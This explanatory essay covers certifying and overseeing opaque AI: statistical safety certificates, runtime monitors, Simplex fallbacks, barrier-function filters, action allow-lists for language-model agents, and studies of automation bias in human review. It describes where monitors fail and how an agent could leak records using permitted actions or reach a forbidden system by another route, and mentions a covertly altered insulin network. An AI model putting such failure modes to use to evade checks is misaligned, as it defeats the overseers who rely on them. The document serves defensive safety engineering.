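A machine that acts repeatedly needs more than a limit on single errors. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for systems that researchers can observe but can't describe mathematically. The method uses a sample of observed steps and can support a statement such as "we are 99% confident that, from at least 95% of safe states, the system stays safe at the next step with a probability of at least 99.9%".

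Suppose an insulin pump has this guarantee and adjusts the dose every five minutes, or 288 times a day. Even if the pump never enters the other 5% of states, the guarantee for a whole day is only 0.999²⁸⁸, or about 75%. The real figure may be much higher, but the certificate doesn't prove it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee safety for every sequence of states, and argue that doing so is infeasible for such systems.

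Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want regulators to certify AI systems by their failure probability. They complain that laws such as the EU's AI Act require developers to control risks without stating how much risk is acceptable. Under their proposal, an authority would first publish a maximum failure probability and the range of conditions in which it applies. The developer would then test the model as follows:

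1. Draw images that the model classifies correctly, such as photographs of pedestrians.
2. Make many copies of each image with random disturbances, such as glare or scratches on the lens.
3. For each copy, record the highest confidence that the model gives to any wrong answer.
4. Check whether these values follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and use the curve to estimate how often a wrong answer would win.
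5. Average the estimates over all images, add a margin for sampling error, and compare the result with the limit.

The proposal has two advantages. An authority would have to decide openly how many failures are acceptable, and others could repeat the test without seeing the company's weights. Levy and Perl argue that formal proofs are infeasible for networks with more than a few thousand nodes. The VGG16 results show that this is too pessimistic for some properties, but formal verification requires the weights.

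The proposed limit is a different matter. For an emergency braking system, Levy and Perl adopt the aviation figure of one failure per billion hours. They calculate the margin for sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, which requires

number of images ≥ ln(1/α) / (2t²)

where t is the margin and α is the accepted chance that the result is wrong. For a margin of one in a billion and 99% confidence, this comes to about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. At a million images a second, the test would take about 73,000 years. For a margin of one in a thousand, 2.3 million images would be enough. The test also measures failures per image and not per hour, and a camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour.

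The bell curve can't make up for this shortage of data. A one-in-a-billion value lies six standard deviations above the average, and a few thousand copies of an image would almost never include one. The developer would have to assume that the curve keeps its shape far beyond the data. Levy and Perl cite evidence that the method came within 1% of the exact answer on ACAS Xu networks in less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. The method is useful for estimating common failures, but it can't confirm a rate of one in a billion. Levy and Perl also accept that the formal guarantee fails when the values don't follow the curve, as often happens when a language model receives text with typing errors.

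The most serious problem for a braking system is in the first step, which limits the test to images that the model already classifies correctly. A model that overlooks one pedestrian in 20 could still pass if glare and scratches rarely change its answer for the other 19. Levy and Perl describe their braking example as a proof of concept and leave a full test on a real system to future work.

The proof by Shakhovska and colleagues also implies that if the tests never include the new sensor, neither this certificate nor conformal prediction can distinguish the insulin network from the copy that adds six units. They also compared two models while letting the hidden input vary slightly during testing instead of keeping it at zero. The models' conformal error rates differed by less than half a percentage point, although the models relied on their inputs in clearly different ways.

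Levy and Perl state that their certificate doesn't address explainability, fairness or conditions outside the tested range. A refused borrower needs reasons, so the certificate would be nearly useless to them. A car also has to detect when it has left the tested conditions, which Levy and Perl leave to a separate runtime monitor.

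## Can an opaque model be made safe by a simpler system around it?

A cap of ten units is a crude safeguard for a neural network that doses insulin, because it doesn't account for the patient's blood sugar. Engineers could instead add a runtime monitor, a small separate program that reads the blood sugar and blocks any dose that would be dangerous at that level. The monitor works with any model, including one too large to verify.

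For machines that move, blocking a bad command may come too late. A car driving towards a wall at 100 km/h and only two metres away will hit it whatever the next command is. The monitor has to intervene earlier, while the car can still stop.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture is a common design for such machines. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its parts: a high-performance controller, a fallback controller with strong safety guarantees, and a decision module that monitors the machine and switches between the two controllers. The high-performance controller can be an opaque neural network. The fallback can be very simple because it only has to keep the machine safe, not finish the job.

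Suppose a neural network drives a car towards a wall at 10 m/s, and the fallback does nothing except brake at 5 m/s². To stop, the car needs

speed² / (2 × braking) = 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 m

Ten times a second, the system repeats these steps:

1. The network proposes a command, such as staying at 10 m/s.
2. The monitor calculates where the car would be a tenth of a second later if it followed that command.
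3. The monitor checks whether the fallback could still stop the car from there.
4. If it could, the car follows the network's command. If not, the fallback takes over and brakes.

If the wall is 12.5 m away and the network keeps outputting 10 m/s, the monitor accepts the command twice, leaving the car 11.5 m and then 10.5 m from the wall. It rejects the third command because that would leave only 9.5 m. The fallback then brakes, and the car stops half a metre from the wall.

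This works whatever the network proposes, because the car starts in a position from which it can stop, the monitor accepts only commands after which it can still stop, and braking never takes that ability away. The argument doesn't depend on how the network works, so engineers need the strictest evidence only for the monitor, the switch and the fallback. These can be short programs that reviewers trace to requirements in the usual way. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that the proof of safety gets no harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it when they change that controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority, since the network can propose anything but the machine acts only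 on proposals that pass the check.

ASTM F3269, a standard practice for unmanned aircraft, follows this approach. According to Hobbs and colleagues, it puts most of the burden of proof on the monitor, the switching logic and the fallback. It also allows several fallbacks, such as one to avoid the ground and another to avoid other aircraft. EASA also accepts monitors as one way to reduce the remaining risk from opacity.

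The network's quality still matters. Suppose it proposes something dangerous once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and fallback fail to handle one such proposal in a million. If these failures are independent, the machine causes harm about once in a billion hours. If the network proposed something dangerous every hour, the machine would cause harm about once in a million hours. Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend that runtime assurance supplement confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

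### A system that has saved a pilot

The main controller can also be a person. Since 2014, F-16 fighter jets have carried Auto GCAS, a system that prevents them from flying into the ground. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g (nine times the force of gravity), and his jet dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS predicted the crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

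A single formula describes every combination of speed and distance at which a car can stop before hitting a wall. For a jet near mountains, such a formula would be too hard to work out in advance. Auto GCAS instead repeatedly simulates its escape manoeuvre and starts it when the simulated path comes too close to the terrain. This method can handle complex situations, but small errors in the predicted path can grow the further ahead the system simulates.

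Simulation also allows the use of a fallback that nobody has proved safe. The monitor checks each escape plan the fallback proposes and keeps the latest one that passed. If the next plan fails the check, the machine follows the stored one. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that this design is safe. In one case study, neural networks provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16s, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

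Designers also have to decide when to return control. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes the fallback in the traditional design as staying in control permanently. That would be a poor choice for an artificial pancreas, one of the paper's test cases, because a single bad proposal would leave the patient with a crude controller from then on. The paper's version returns control to the network and can retrain it while the system is running. But if the system returns control too early, the network may repeat its bad proposal, and control will switch back and forth between the network and the fallback. Auto GCAS avoids this by holding its manoeuvre until the jet is clear of the ground.

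### What the proof takes for granted

The proof for the car holds only under several assumptions, and each can fail:

| Assumption | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The monitor knows the car's distance and speed | A sensor reports 15 m when the wall is 9 m away |
| The fallback performs as expected | On a wet road the car brakes at only 4 m/s², so it needs 12.5 m |
| The switch is fast enough | The check takes half a second, and the car travels another 5 m |
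| The fallback ends in a safe state | The car stops on a railway crossing |
| The rule covers the danger | The monitor checks for the wall but not for a cyclist |

Engineers can allow for some of these failures with a margin, for example by making the car brake while it still has 15 m left. The margin makes the car safer but the network less useful, because the monitor now rejects commands that would have done no harm.

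### A safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules for self-driving cars from the company Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start with the rule that a car must not hit another from behind. They imagine the worst reasonable case, in which the car in front brakes hard while the car behind is still accelerating. The minimum distance is

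d = v_r·ρ + ½·a_accel·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a_accel)² / (2·a_brake) − v_f² / (2·a_front)

or zero if this comes out negative. The symbols mean:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v_r | Speed of the rear car | 20 m/s |
| v_f | Speed of the front car | 20 m/s |
| ρ | Response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| a_accel | The most the rear car accelerates during its response time | 2 m/s² |
| a_brake | The least the rear car brakes afterwards | 5 m/s² |
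| a_front | The most the front car brakes | 8 m/s² |

With these figures,

d = 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25 = 29.35 m

The rear car travels 10.25 m before it begins to brake and another 44.1 m before it stops. The front car stops after 25 m, so the rear car needs a gap of about 29 m.

A neural network can choose how to drive as long as the gap is larger than this. If the gap becomes too small, the car may not accelerate at more than 2 m/s² during its response time, and it must then brake at 5 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. When several cars are nearby, the system works out the highest acceleration that each one allows and obeys the lowest of these limits. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents formal safety theorems for such rules, both for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars approaching each other. For two approaching cars, each travelling at 20 m/s, the minimum safe gap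 is about 109 m if both respond and brake like the rear car above.

The safe distance depends heavily on the assumed figures. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the safe distance is 34.35 m, so a car that follows at 29.35 m might hit it. If the rear car can brake at only 3 m/s² on a wet road, it needs 58.75 m. Designers could assume that the front car might stop instantly, which would require 54.35 m even on a dry road, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that such cautious driving would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set the figures, because these determine what road users may expect of one another.

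The RSS rules are meant to ensure that a self-driving car does not cause an accident. They don't guarantee that it will never be in one, since another car can always swerve into it.

### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

A sudden switch from normal driving to full braking is unpleasant for passengers and can wear out the machine. Control barrier functions allow a gentler intervention. Engineers choose a quantity h that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of safety. They then permit only commands for which

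rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a positive constant. Suppose a warehouse robot can set its speed directly, h is its distance from a wall in metres, and α is 0.5 per second. At 20 m from the wall, the robot may approach at up to 10 m/s, and at 4 m it may approach at up to 2 m/s. It has to go more and more slowly, so it never hits the wall. If a network proposes 8 m/s at a distance of 4 m, the filter chooses the closest permitted command, which is 2 m/s.

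Finding a suitable h is much harder for a machine that can't change its speed instantly, because h must also reflect what the machine's brakes or engines can do. When engineers have no equations for the machine, they can look for h in recorded data. Wu and colleagues' method does this, so its guarantee is only statistical and covers one step at a time.

A shield does a similar job for a model that chooses from a few separate actions. If the robot's network ranks going forward first, going left second and waiting third, but going forward could lead to an unavoidable collision, the shield removes that option and the robot goes left. Engineers can also use a shield while a network learns by trial and error, so that it can learn without crashing. However, a network trained only with a shield may never learn to avoid these dangers itself, so it could be unsafe without one.

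### Fourteen tests on a fighter jet

In September 2024, researchers tested a filter based on barrier functions on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, believe this was the first use of such a method on a full-size aircraft with fixed wings. Their filter, Guardrails, mixes the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

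The value of λ is near 0 when the aircraft is far from a safety limit and rises to 1 at the limit. If the pilot commands 4 g, the backup commands 1 g and λ is one third, the aircraft receives a 3 g command. The backup manoeuvre is a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, which takes the aircraft away from a forbidden area.

Singletary and colleagues ran 14 tests over five flights. In one, the filter had to keep the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to break through both limits. Others combined a minimum altitude with a forbidden area and a limit of 4 g. The researchers report that the filter passed all 14 tests and that the aircraft never left the permitted altitudes or entered the forbidden area.

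The load on the aircraft exceeded its limit by fractions of a g, because the filter limited only the commanded load and the real aircraft responded differently from the simple model. The filter also intervened fairly far above the minimum altitude, and the aircraft bounced gently up and down when the pilot kept pushing against the filter. A stronger intervention would have reduced the bouncing, but the researchers wanted the pilot to keep some control.

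A human flew the aircraft in all these tests, so they don't show how well the filter would work with a neural network. The mathematical guarantee applies to both human pilots and neural networks, and a pilot trying to break the rules is a demanding test. But the filter's task was easier than a self-driving car's, because it enforced limits on altitude, position and load, which ordinary instruments can measure without having to recognise anything in a camera image.

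### Storing the right answers

Engineers can correct a network's mistakes one by one if they already know the right output for every input they care about. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) does this for simplified versions of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. The networks that replace the bulky tables of advice get some entries wrong.

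The researchers run the network on every entry in the table and store the correct advice in a short list for each one the network gets wrong. In flight, the system gives the stored advice if the situation is on the list and otherwise uses the network. If a table had a million entries and the network got 97% of them right, the list would need only 30,000 entries. The best networks in the study were at least that accurate, and the combined system was almost 1,000 times smaller than the original table for horizontal advice and more than 10 times smaller for vertical advice.

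The result matches the table at every point on a grid of distances, angles and other values. A real aircraft is usually between these points, which this check does not cover. An earlier version of the method divided a smaller problem into 304,000 boxes and used formal verification on each, so its guarantee also covered the space inside them. Neither method would work for the landing camera, because it has no such table.

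### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can check the input as well as the output. If an input lies outside the operational design domain, the system can ignore the model's answer and use the fallback. The simplest check compares each value with a permitted range. For example, an insulin system that expects millimoles per litre might reject a blood sugar reading of 180. A more complex detector measures how far an input is from the training examples and raises an alarm if the distance is unusually large.

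A detector that flags any value that was not in the training data could catch the extra six units in the altered insulin network. Testers would find them only if they thought of trying the new sensor. The detector would raise an alarm the first time the hospital used that sensor, even if nobody had suspected the alteration.

A detector of unfamiliar inputs would not help with clinic 7. When the clinic begins to treat everybody in its district, its records look as familiar as before, and only the relation between the inputs and the right dose changes.

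Engineers also have to decide how unusual an image must be before the detector rejects it. If a detector wrongly rejects one normal image in 1,000, a camera that takes 30 images a second will cause 108 false alarms an hour. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce that number, but the system would then react more slowly to real fog.

### Limits on language models

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a short piece of text such as a word or a digit. At each step it gives every possible token a probability. Constrained decoding adds a program with a grammar, a set of rules for the required format, which removes every token that would break the rules. The remaining probabilities are scaled up so that they add to 1:

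new probability = old probability / total old probability of all permitted tokens

Suppose a hospital wants a form with a dose from 0 to 10 in whole units. The grammar permits any digit at the start of the dose. After a 1, it permits only a 0 or the end of the number, and after any other digit it permits only the end. The finished form therefore can't contain a dose of 14, whatever the doctor or the patient typed. This guarantee doesn't depend on the model's training. However, the form may be incomplete if the model reaches its length limit.

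The grammar doesn't ensure that the dose is correct. Suppose the model is about to write 14 and has written the 1. The next token has a 95% chance of being 4, a 2% chance of being 0, and a 1% chance of ending the number. The grammar removes the 4 and all other forbidden tokens, which leaves a two-thirds chance of 10 and a one-third chance of 1. A nurse would probably have questioned a dose of 14, but 10 and 1 both look normal.

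The format can also prevent a safe answer. If the model has no way to report that the blood sugar reading is missing, it has to invent a dose. Designers should include an option such as "cannot determine", although the format can't ensure that the model chooses it when it should.

An agent, a language model that carries out tasks with software tools, needs limits on its actions as well as its words. Developers can give it a fixed list of permitted actions. A hospital agent might be allowed to read a patient's record and draft a prescription, but not issue one. Ordinary software outside the model checks each request against the list, so the model can't get a forbidden action approved by arguing for it. The check protects the hospital only if the agent can't change the list or reach the prescription system by another route.

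The list also has to restrict how the agent uses each action. Permission to send emails is much safer if it covers only addresses inside the hospital. Otherwise, an agent that may read records and send emails could leak a patient's history using only permitted actions. Some tools are so general that listing them achieves little. An agent that may run any program it writes can do almost anything the computer can do, even if that is the only action on the list.

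### Where the simpler system fails

A monitor is least useful when it relies on the same information as the model. If a camera network misses the car in front, RSS has no gap to calculate and the monitor will accept full speed. The two fail together, as two networks trained on similar images can. If the network proposes something dangerous once in 1,000 hours and one in 100 of these errors also gets past the monitor, harm occurs at least once in 100,000 hours, instead of once in a billion hours.

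Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose detecting every object with at least two independent sensing systems. They claim this could limit deaths to one per billion hours of driving with only about 100,000 hours of recorded data. But the claim depends on how independent the systems are, and a radar and a camera are more likely to be independent than two cameras.

Bad data can also make a safety system dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a faulty navigation unit could cause Auto GCAS to roll a jet upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore checks its own sources and does not intervene if a part it relies on has failed. This prevents a false recovery but leaves the pilot without the system's protection against a real crash.

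Needless interventions are a problem even when they are harmless. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off. To find an acceptable moment to intervene, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. They concluded that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Intervening that late helps keep pilots' trust but leaves little room for error.

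Some machines have no safe state within reach. A car can usually stop, but stopping in the fast lane of a motorway is dangerous. An aeroplane can't stop mid-flight, so its fallback might be to circle until it runs low on fuel. An insulin pump can stop for a short time, but the patient will become ill if it stays off. Designers may name a person as the fallback, which helps only if that person can take over in time.

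Rules can also conflict. A drone may be about to both hit the ground and enter a forbidden area. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system that deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, so it might avoid the ground by flying into the forbidden area. A fallback that considers both dangers together may find a better maneuver, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

Other harms are difficult to express as a rule. A monitor can check the gap between two cars because engineers can measure it and agree on how large it should be. A bank's monitor could block refusals for applicants above a certain income, but it can't detect a wrongly refused loan, because nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

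## Do explanations help people catch the model's mistakes?

A bank can ask a loan officer to review a model's recommendations, since it can't build a monitor that recognises every wrongly refused loan. The FDA's exemption for advisory software relies on a similar review by a doctor. Both assume that a reviewer who sees the model's outputs and explanations will accept the correct outputs and reject the wrong ones. Researchers call this appropriate reliance, and in most of their experiments explanations have not produced it.

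### How a good average can hide missed mistakes

Suppose a model recommends approving or refusing 100 loans and is right about 80 of them. A loan officer makes the final decisions, first without explanations and then with them:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations she accepts (out of 80) | 68 | 76 |
| Wrong recommendations she rejects (out of 20) | 10 | 4 |
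| Correct decisions (out of 100) | 78 | 80 |

With the explanations, she catches only four of the model's mistakes instead of ten. Her accuracy still rises by two points, to 80 percent, but she could have reached that by accepting every recommendation unread.

Some studies can't show whether explanations help people catch a model's mistakes. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) tested only correct advice, so anything that made people trust the AI more would have raised their scores.

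In other studies, the model was much better than the people at the task. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight earlier experiments in which people made decisions with the help of a model and explanations of its output. In one, people recognised fake hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy on their own and 74.6% with the model, while the model alone reached 87.0%. The model alone did at least as well as people and the model together in all eight experiments.

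Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some participants saw only the model's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as the words in the review that LIME identified as most important.

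On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. Together they reached 89% when the model showed its confidence but no explanation, and 88% when it showed both. Explanations did not significantly help on the other two tasks either. They tended to make people accept the model's answer whether it was right or wrong, which raised accuracy on some questions and lowered it on others. Even explanations written by a human expert did not significantly improve accuracy overall.

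Book reviews were a partial exception. When the model misjudged a review, people who saw an explanation of its answer did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Most people could judge these reviews correctly on their own, so they may have noticed the model's mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

### A readable model can distract its user

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing the model itself, rather than a post-hoc explanation, helps people catch its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple linear model. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some people saw how much the model added for each bathroom, square foot and so on.

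The researchers included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high. People who could see the formula could work out that the two extra bathrooms accounted for $700,000, yet they corrected the price less than those who couldn't see it. The same thing happened in a second experiment with lower prices.

The likely reason is that the formula gave people more numbers to look at, so fewer noticed the odd combination of rooms. In a fourth experiment, the researchers warned people that the apartment was unusual. People then corrected the model more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference.

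The researchers had designed the apartment by reading the formula and noticing that it overvalued bathrooms. A readable model helped them because they were looking for a fault and had plenty of time, while the participants were trying to estimate a price. The participants were also members of the public, so the result may not apply to estate agents or doctors, who know which details matter.

### Doctors and deliberately biased advice

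*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) describes two kinds of mistake that automation bias can lead to. In an error of commission, a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, she fails to act because the system did not prompt her. Explanations can't prevent many errors of omission, because if a sepsis alarm doesn't go off, for example, there is no alert to explain.

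Errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, can be very common. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

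*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from bad advice. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states diagnosed patients whose lungs were failing from pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each clinician saw two cases without AI advice, then six with it. The advice came from a normal model in three of the six cases and from a deliberately biased model in the other three. One biased model, for example, rated pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over.

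The researchers randomly chose about half of the clinicians to see explanations as well. These were heat maps that marked the parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on. Without AI advice, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The advice changed their accuracy by the following number of percentage points:

| Model | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | +2.9 | +4.4 |
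| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps seem to have recovered about two of the 11 points of accuracy that clinicians lost with the biased models, but this could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the heat maps' effect runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians less accurate than they were with no AI.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (2023) reports that the heat maps did highlight irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To notice the problem, a clinician had to realise that bone density reveals age, and that the model was therefore diagnosing pneumonia from the patient's age. The sentence "pneumonia is likely because this patient is over 80" might have been easier to reject, but the study did not test it. An explanation can therefore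 be faithful and still fail to expose a model's mistake, because the reader doesn't understand what it implies.

A smaller study found no clear benefit from heat maps even with ordinary advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reports that 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% when a heat map was added to the prediction. The increase from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

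### Wrong answers from language models

Language models can give their reasons in ordinary sentences, which are easier to understand than a heat map but may also be more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice for three of the patients.

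About 70% of participants chose to consult the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with altered advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. That difference is an average over all six patients, although only three had bad advice. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each affected patient.

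Doctors can also rely on a model too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors scored 76% with a language model and 74% without. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had access to it must have ignored or missed much of its good advice.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, measured both problems. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. Some radiologists worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats, and followed it this often:

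| Format of the advice | When the diagnosis was right | When the diagnosis was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

The figures vary within each range depending on whether the explanation given with the diagnosis was itself correct. For the list of five, the figures are how often radiologists chose the top diagnosis.

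Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, 12.2 percentage points above those without AI and 7.2 points above those who saw little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. The table supports this only when they are compared with radiologists who saw the list of five diagnoses. Radiologists who saw detailed reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost no explanation. These two groups differed more in how often they accepted correct diagnoses.

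The step-by-step advice was also more accurate. It was right about 80% of the patients, compared with 75% for the diagnosis with little explanation. After adjusting for this, the researchers still found an advantage for step-by-step reasoning, but it was no longer statistically significant when they looked only at patients for whom all three formats were right or all three were wrong. There is also little data on mistakes, since only 23 radiologists saw the step-by-step reasoning and it was wrong about only four patients.

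The study shows that an explanation can make people worse at catching mistakes. When radiologists saw a list of five possible diagnoses, they chose the first entry most of the time, even when it was wrong. Doctors often list several diagnoses themselves to avoid settling on one too early, but Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so people stop thinking of other possibilities.

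### What helped people reject wrong advice

People seem to reject wrong advice more often when they can check it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) reports that people defer to a model more when its output is harder to confirm independently. Suppose the insulin network recommends eight units, with the explanation that the meal contains 80 grams of carbohydrate. A nurse who can see that the plate holds about 40 grams can reject the dose immediately. She couldn't check a heat map or a SHAP value of 0.31 against the plate in this way.

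Even an explanation of a wrong answer can contain useful facts. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (2025) studied people without medical training who read radiology reports. On some tasks, both the readers and the AI were wrong at first, but the readers shifted to the right answer after seeing the AI's explanation.

An explanation also has to be short enough to follow. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out what various readable models would predict. People made more mistakes as the calculation took more steps.

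Another approach is to ask people for their own judgement before they see the model's. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did this in their third experiment, and people who saw the formula corrected the model's overestimate of the apartment's price just as well as people who didn't. The researchers think estimating first encouraged people to look at the apartment properly. But they had also stopped asking people to guess the model's prediction. Guessing it may have pulled estimates towards the model's in the earlier experiments, so the change in order may not fully explain the result.

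Asking people for their own judgement before they see a model's advice can also make good advice less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved doctors' accuracy when given before the doctors had formed their own ideas, but hardly helped when given afterwards. A hospital that uses this method to guard against a model's mistakes may therefore lose some of the benefit when the model is right.

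A warning about a particular output can work better than an explanation of it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial of 72 doctors trained in using AI. They could consult ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six patients, and the advice for three contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. The colour was based on the average rating by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

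The trial can't separate the effect of the lights from that of the accuracy figure. The lights may also work less well in practice. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so the other three models weren't especially likely to make the same ones. When a language model makes a mistake of its own, other models with similar training may make it too and show a green light.

The evidence on training is less clear. The doctors in Pakistan still followed bad advice after 20 hours of training, but the trial had no untrained doctors to compare them with, so they might have done even worse without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) mentions other recent work in which doctors seemed to benefit more from language models after training. However, someone can benefit more overall without catching more mistakes, as the loan officer's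 figures showed.

All these experiments include far more mistakes than most organisations would tolerate. The advice was wrong for 12 of 40 mammograms and three of the six patients in each ChatGPT trial. If a model is wrong once in 1,000 cases, its users may pay less attention because they have seen it succeed so often. But they may also be more surprised by an absurd output and look at it more closely. The experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

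### How much time people have

The step-by-step explanations in the radiology study were about 189 words long, which takes 47 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. The radiologists had no time limit, but a driver, or a pilot close to landing, may have only a few seconds to intervene. An alarm that they have already learned to act on is more useful to them than a long explanation.

How much time a loan officer has to check the model's explanations depends on how many applications her employer gives her. With 40 in an eight-hour day, she has 12 minutes for each, which is enough to compare the model's reasons with a payslip and a bank statement. With 400, she has 72 seconds, which is enough to read the explanation but probably not to check whether it is true.

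People with enough time don't always use it well. The doctors in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per patient and could consult other sources, but the inserted errors still lowered their scores.

### Is a human in the loop a real safeguard?

Regulators and companies often say a system has a "human in the loop" if a person can review or overrule its outputs. In 2026, several authorities questioned how much protection this gives.

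Jakubowski (2026) reported in February, in *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales*, that industry participants had told the Bank of England that the human-in-the-loop model, in which people review an AI system's outputs, was breaking down. They were concerned that generative and agentic systems were moving into banks' core processes and straining existing controls. If a system produces 100,000 outputs a day and a reviewer can check 200, the bank needs 500 reviewers to check them all.

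In May, regulators similarly warned that human oversight of individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026). They considered it more important for financial institutions to make someone accountable for the whole process in which they use it. One version of the report attributes this view to executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors the global financial system. Another attributes it to the Bank of England and IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, so the FSB's part is uncertain. Both versions describe the views of individual officials, not formal rules.

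The experiments support the first half of this argument. Suppose a model makes 500 mistakes in 10,000 loan decisions. If reviewers follow 30% of its wrong recommendations, as the radiologists did with step-by-step reasoning, 150 mistakes remain. If they follow 80%, the worst figure for the list of five, 400 remain. A bank can't tell how many mistakes will remain just from knowing that it has reviewers.

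Someone responsible for the whole process could find out whether reviewers catch the model's mistakes. The bank could occasionally give them a test file with a recommendation it knows is wrong, and count how often they reject that recommendation. But naming a responsible person doesn't catch mistakes by itself, and a refused applicant still needs somebody to look at her own file.

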